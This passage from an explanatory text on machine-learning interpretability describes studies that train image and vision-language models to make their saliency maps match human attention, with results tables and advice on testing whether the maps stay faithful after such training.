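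Another experiment in the harmonisation study avoids this problem because it doesn't use the networks' saliency maps. The researchers gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its important region visible. They gave the networks the same pictures and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the region appeared. More accurate networks again resembled people less. The harmonised transformer resembled people more than the ordinary one, although its training hadn't included this task. This suggests that harmonisation changed what information the network could use, as well as how its maps looked.

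Researchers still use ClickMe as a benchmark. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) tested networks trained to classify images, to generate them, or both. Networks trained for both matched people best on ClickMe and on the study's other benchmarks.

### Guiding a network with eye movements

In *Guiding Visual Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Dyck, Denzler and Gruber (2022) changed the training images but not the loss. They recorded the eye movements of 48 people who sorted photographs into 12 categories. For one set of networks, they blurred the parts people had hardly looked at, and for another, the parts people had looked at most. They compared the networks' Grad-CAM maps with human gaze on new, unblurred photographs.

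| Training photographs | Median match with gaze (transformed correlation) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.24 | 88.3% |
| Only the parts people looked at are sharp | 0.23 | 82.2% |
| Only the other parts are sharp | 0.10 | 81.1% |

Blurring could steer the networks away from where people look but not towards it, and both versions lost accuracy. One likely reason is that the researchers retrained only the end of each network, so training could change how much weight Grad-CAM gave to each feature map but not the feature maps themselves.

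### Rewarding a vision-language model for its maps

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, trained models that write out their reasoning before they answer a question about a picture. Their saliency map estimates how much each patch of the picture contributed to the answer by way of the written reasoning. Each of the 8,080 training questions came with a box around the relevant part of the picture, and the model received this reward:

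$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + \frac{\text{heat inside the box}}{\text{heat in the whole picture}}$$

The first term of the reward is 1 if the answer is correct, and the second is 1 if it is properly laid out. Otherwise, each is 0. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The map can affect the reward as much as the answer's correctness does. For example, a wrong answer with all the map's heat in the box gets a reward of 2, the same as a correct answer with no heat there, if both are properly laid out.

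In the larger of the two models, training with the map reward raised the share of heat inside the boxes from 19.3% to 30.1% on test questions. Similar training without that reward reached 25.3%. The map reward also raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.5%, which is better evidence of a real improvement because the benchmarks don't score the maps.

The share of heat in the box measures agreement with humans, but Gong and colleagues describe a high share as a sign of faithful reasoning. They did test faithfulness by deletion, and their maps did as well as or better than most rival methods. But the main results of that test come from a model that hadn't yet been trained with the map reward, so they don't show whether the maps stayed faithful after the model learned to produce maps that earn a higher reward.

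### When the score becomes the target

If the protest team adds a training penalty for maps that don't match the coders, the classifier may learn to use the placards, or it may keep using the watermark while its weights change so that the map marks the placards. Either change would reduce the penalty. Heo and colleagues retrained classifiers and showed that maps can change in the second way with little loss of accuracy.

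If such training makes the maps mark the placards 99% of the time, whether or not the classifier uses the watermark, a map that marks the placards is no evidence of which the classifier uses. Scoring the maps on new photographs doesn't solve this, because the classifier may have learned to produce maps that mark the placards in any protest photograph.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of training networks to ignore a known shortcut. In one experiment, squares added to small pictures of clothes indicated the label in the training images but not in the test images. The middle columns of the table show scores for how much each kind of saliency map focused on the squares, and lower scores are better.

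| Training | Plain derivative | Grad-CAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.0% | 34.8% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| Penalty on derivative maps | 0.0% | 24.2% | 27.4% | 89.4% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 2.1% | 4.6% | 38.1% | 78.6% |
| Reward for Grad-CAM maps of the right region | 29.4% | 27.8% | 51.4% | 58.2% |

The derivative penalty removed the squares completely from the derivative maps, but Grad-CAM and LIME still marked them. These maps alone don't show whether the network still used the squares. The test accuracy suggests it didn't, because a network trained without any squares reached 89.1%. In the last row, the reward improved the Grad-CAM maps somewhat, but accuracy was no better than with ordinary training.

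Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found a similar gap in medical images. They penalised networks for saliency outside regions that experts had marked. On artificial pictures with a planted shortcut, networks whose maps matched the marked regions better were also more accurate once the shortcut stopped working. On real medical images, map agreement and accuracy were not strongly linked. They also trained a network on artificial pictures with everything outside the marked region scrambled, which prevented it from learning the shortcut, but its maps still highlighted the place where the shortcut appeared.

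If the protest team trains on its coders' regions, it should therefore hold back three kinds of test.

- **Other explanation methods.** If the team trained on derivative maps, it can check the classifier with RISE or LIME, which hide parts of the image instead. A disagreement is a reason to investigate, but either map may be wrong.
- **Deletion.** The team has to run this on the finished classifier, since a result from before the training doesn't show that the maps are still faithful.
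- **Accuracy without the shortcut.** The team can remove the watermark from protest photographs and add it to others. For shortcuts it doesn't know about, it needs photographs from a different news agency, labelled by the same coders.

The last test is the most direct because it doesn't depend on any map. The team should also run all three tests on a second classifier, trained on the same photographs without the extra term, to see how much of any improvement comes from matching the coders.
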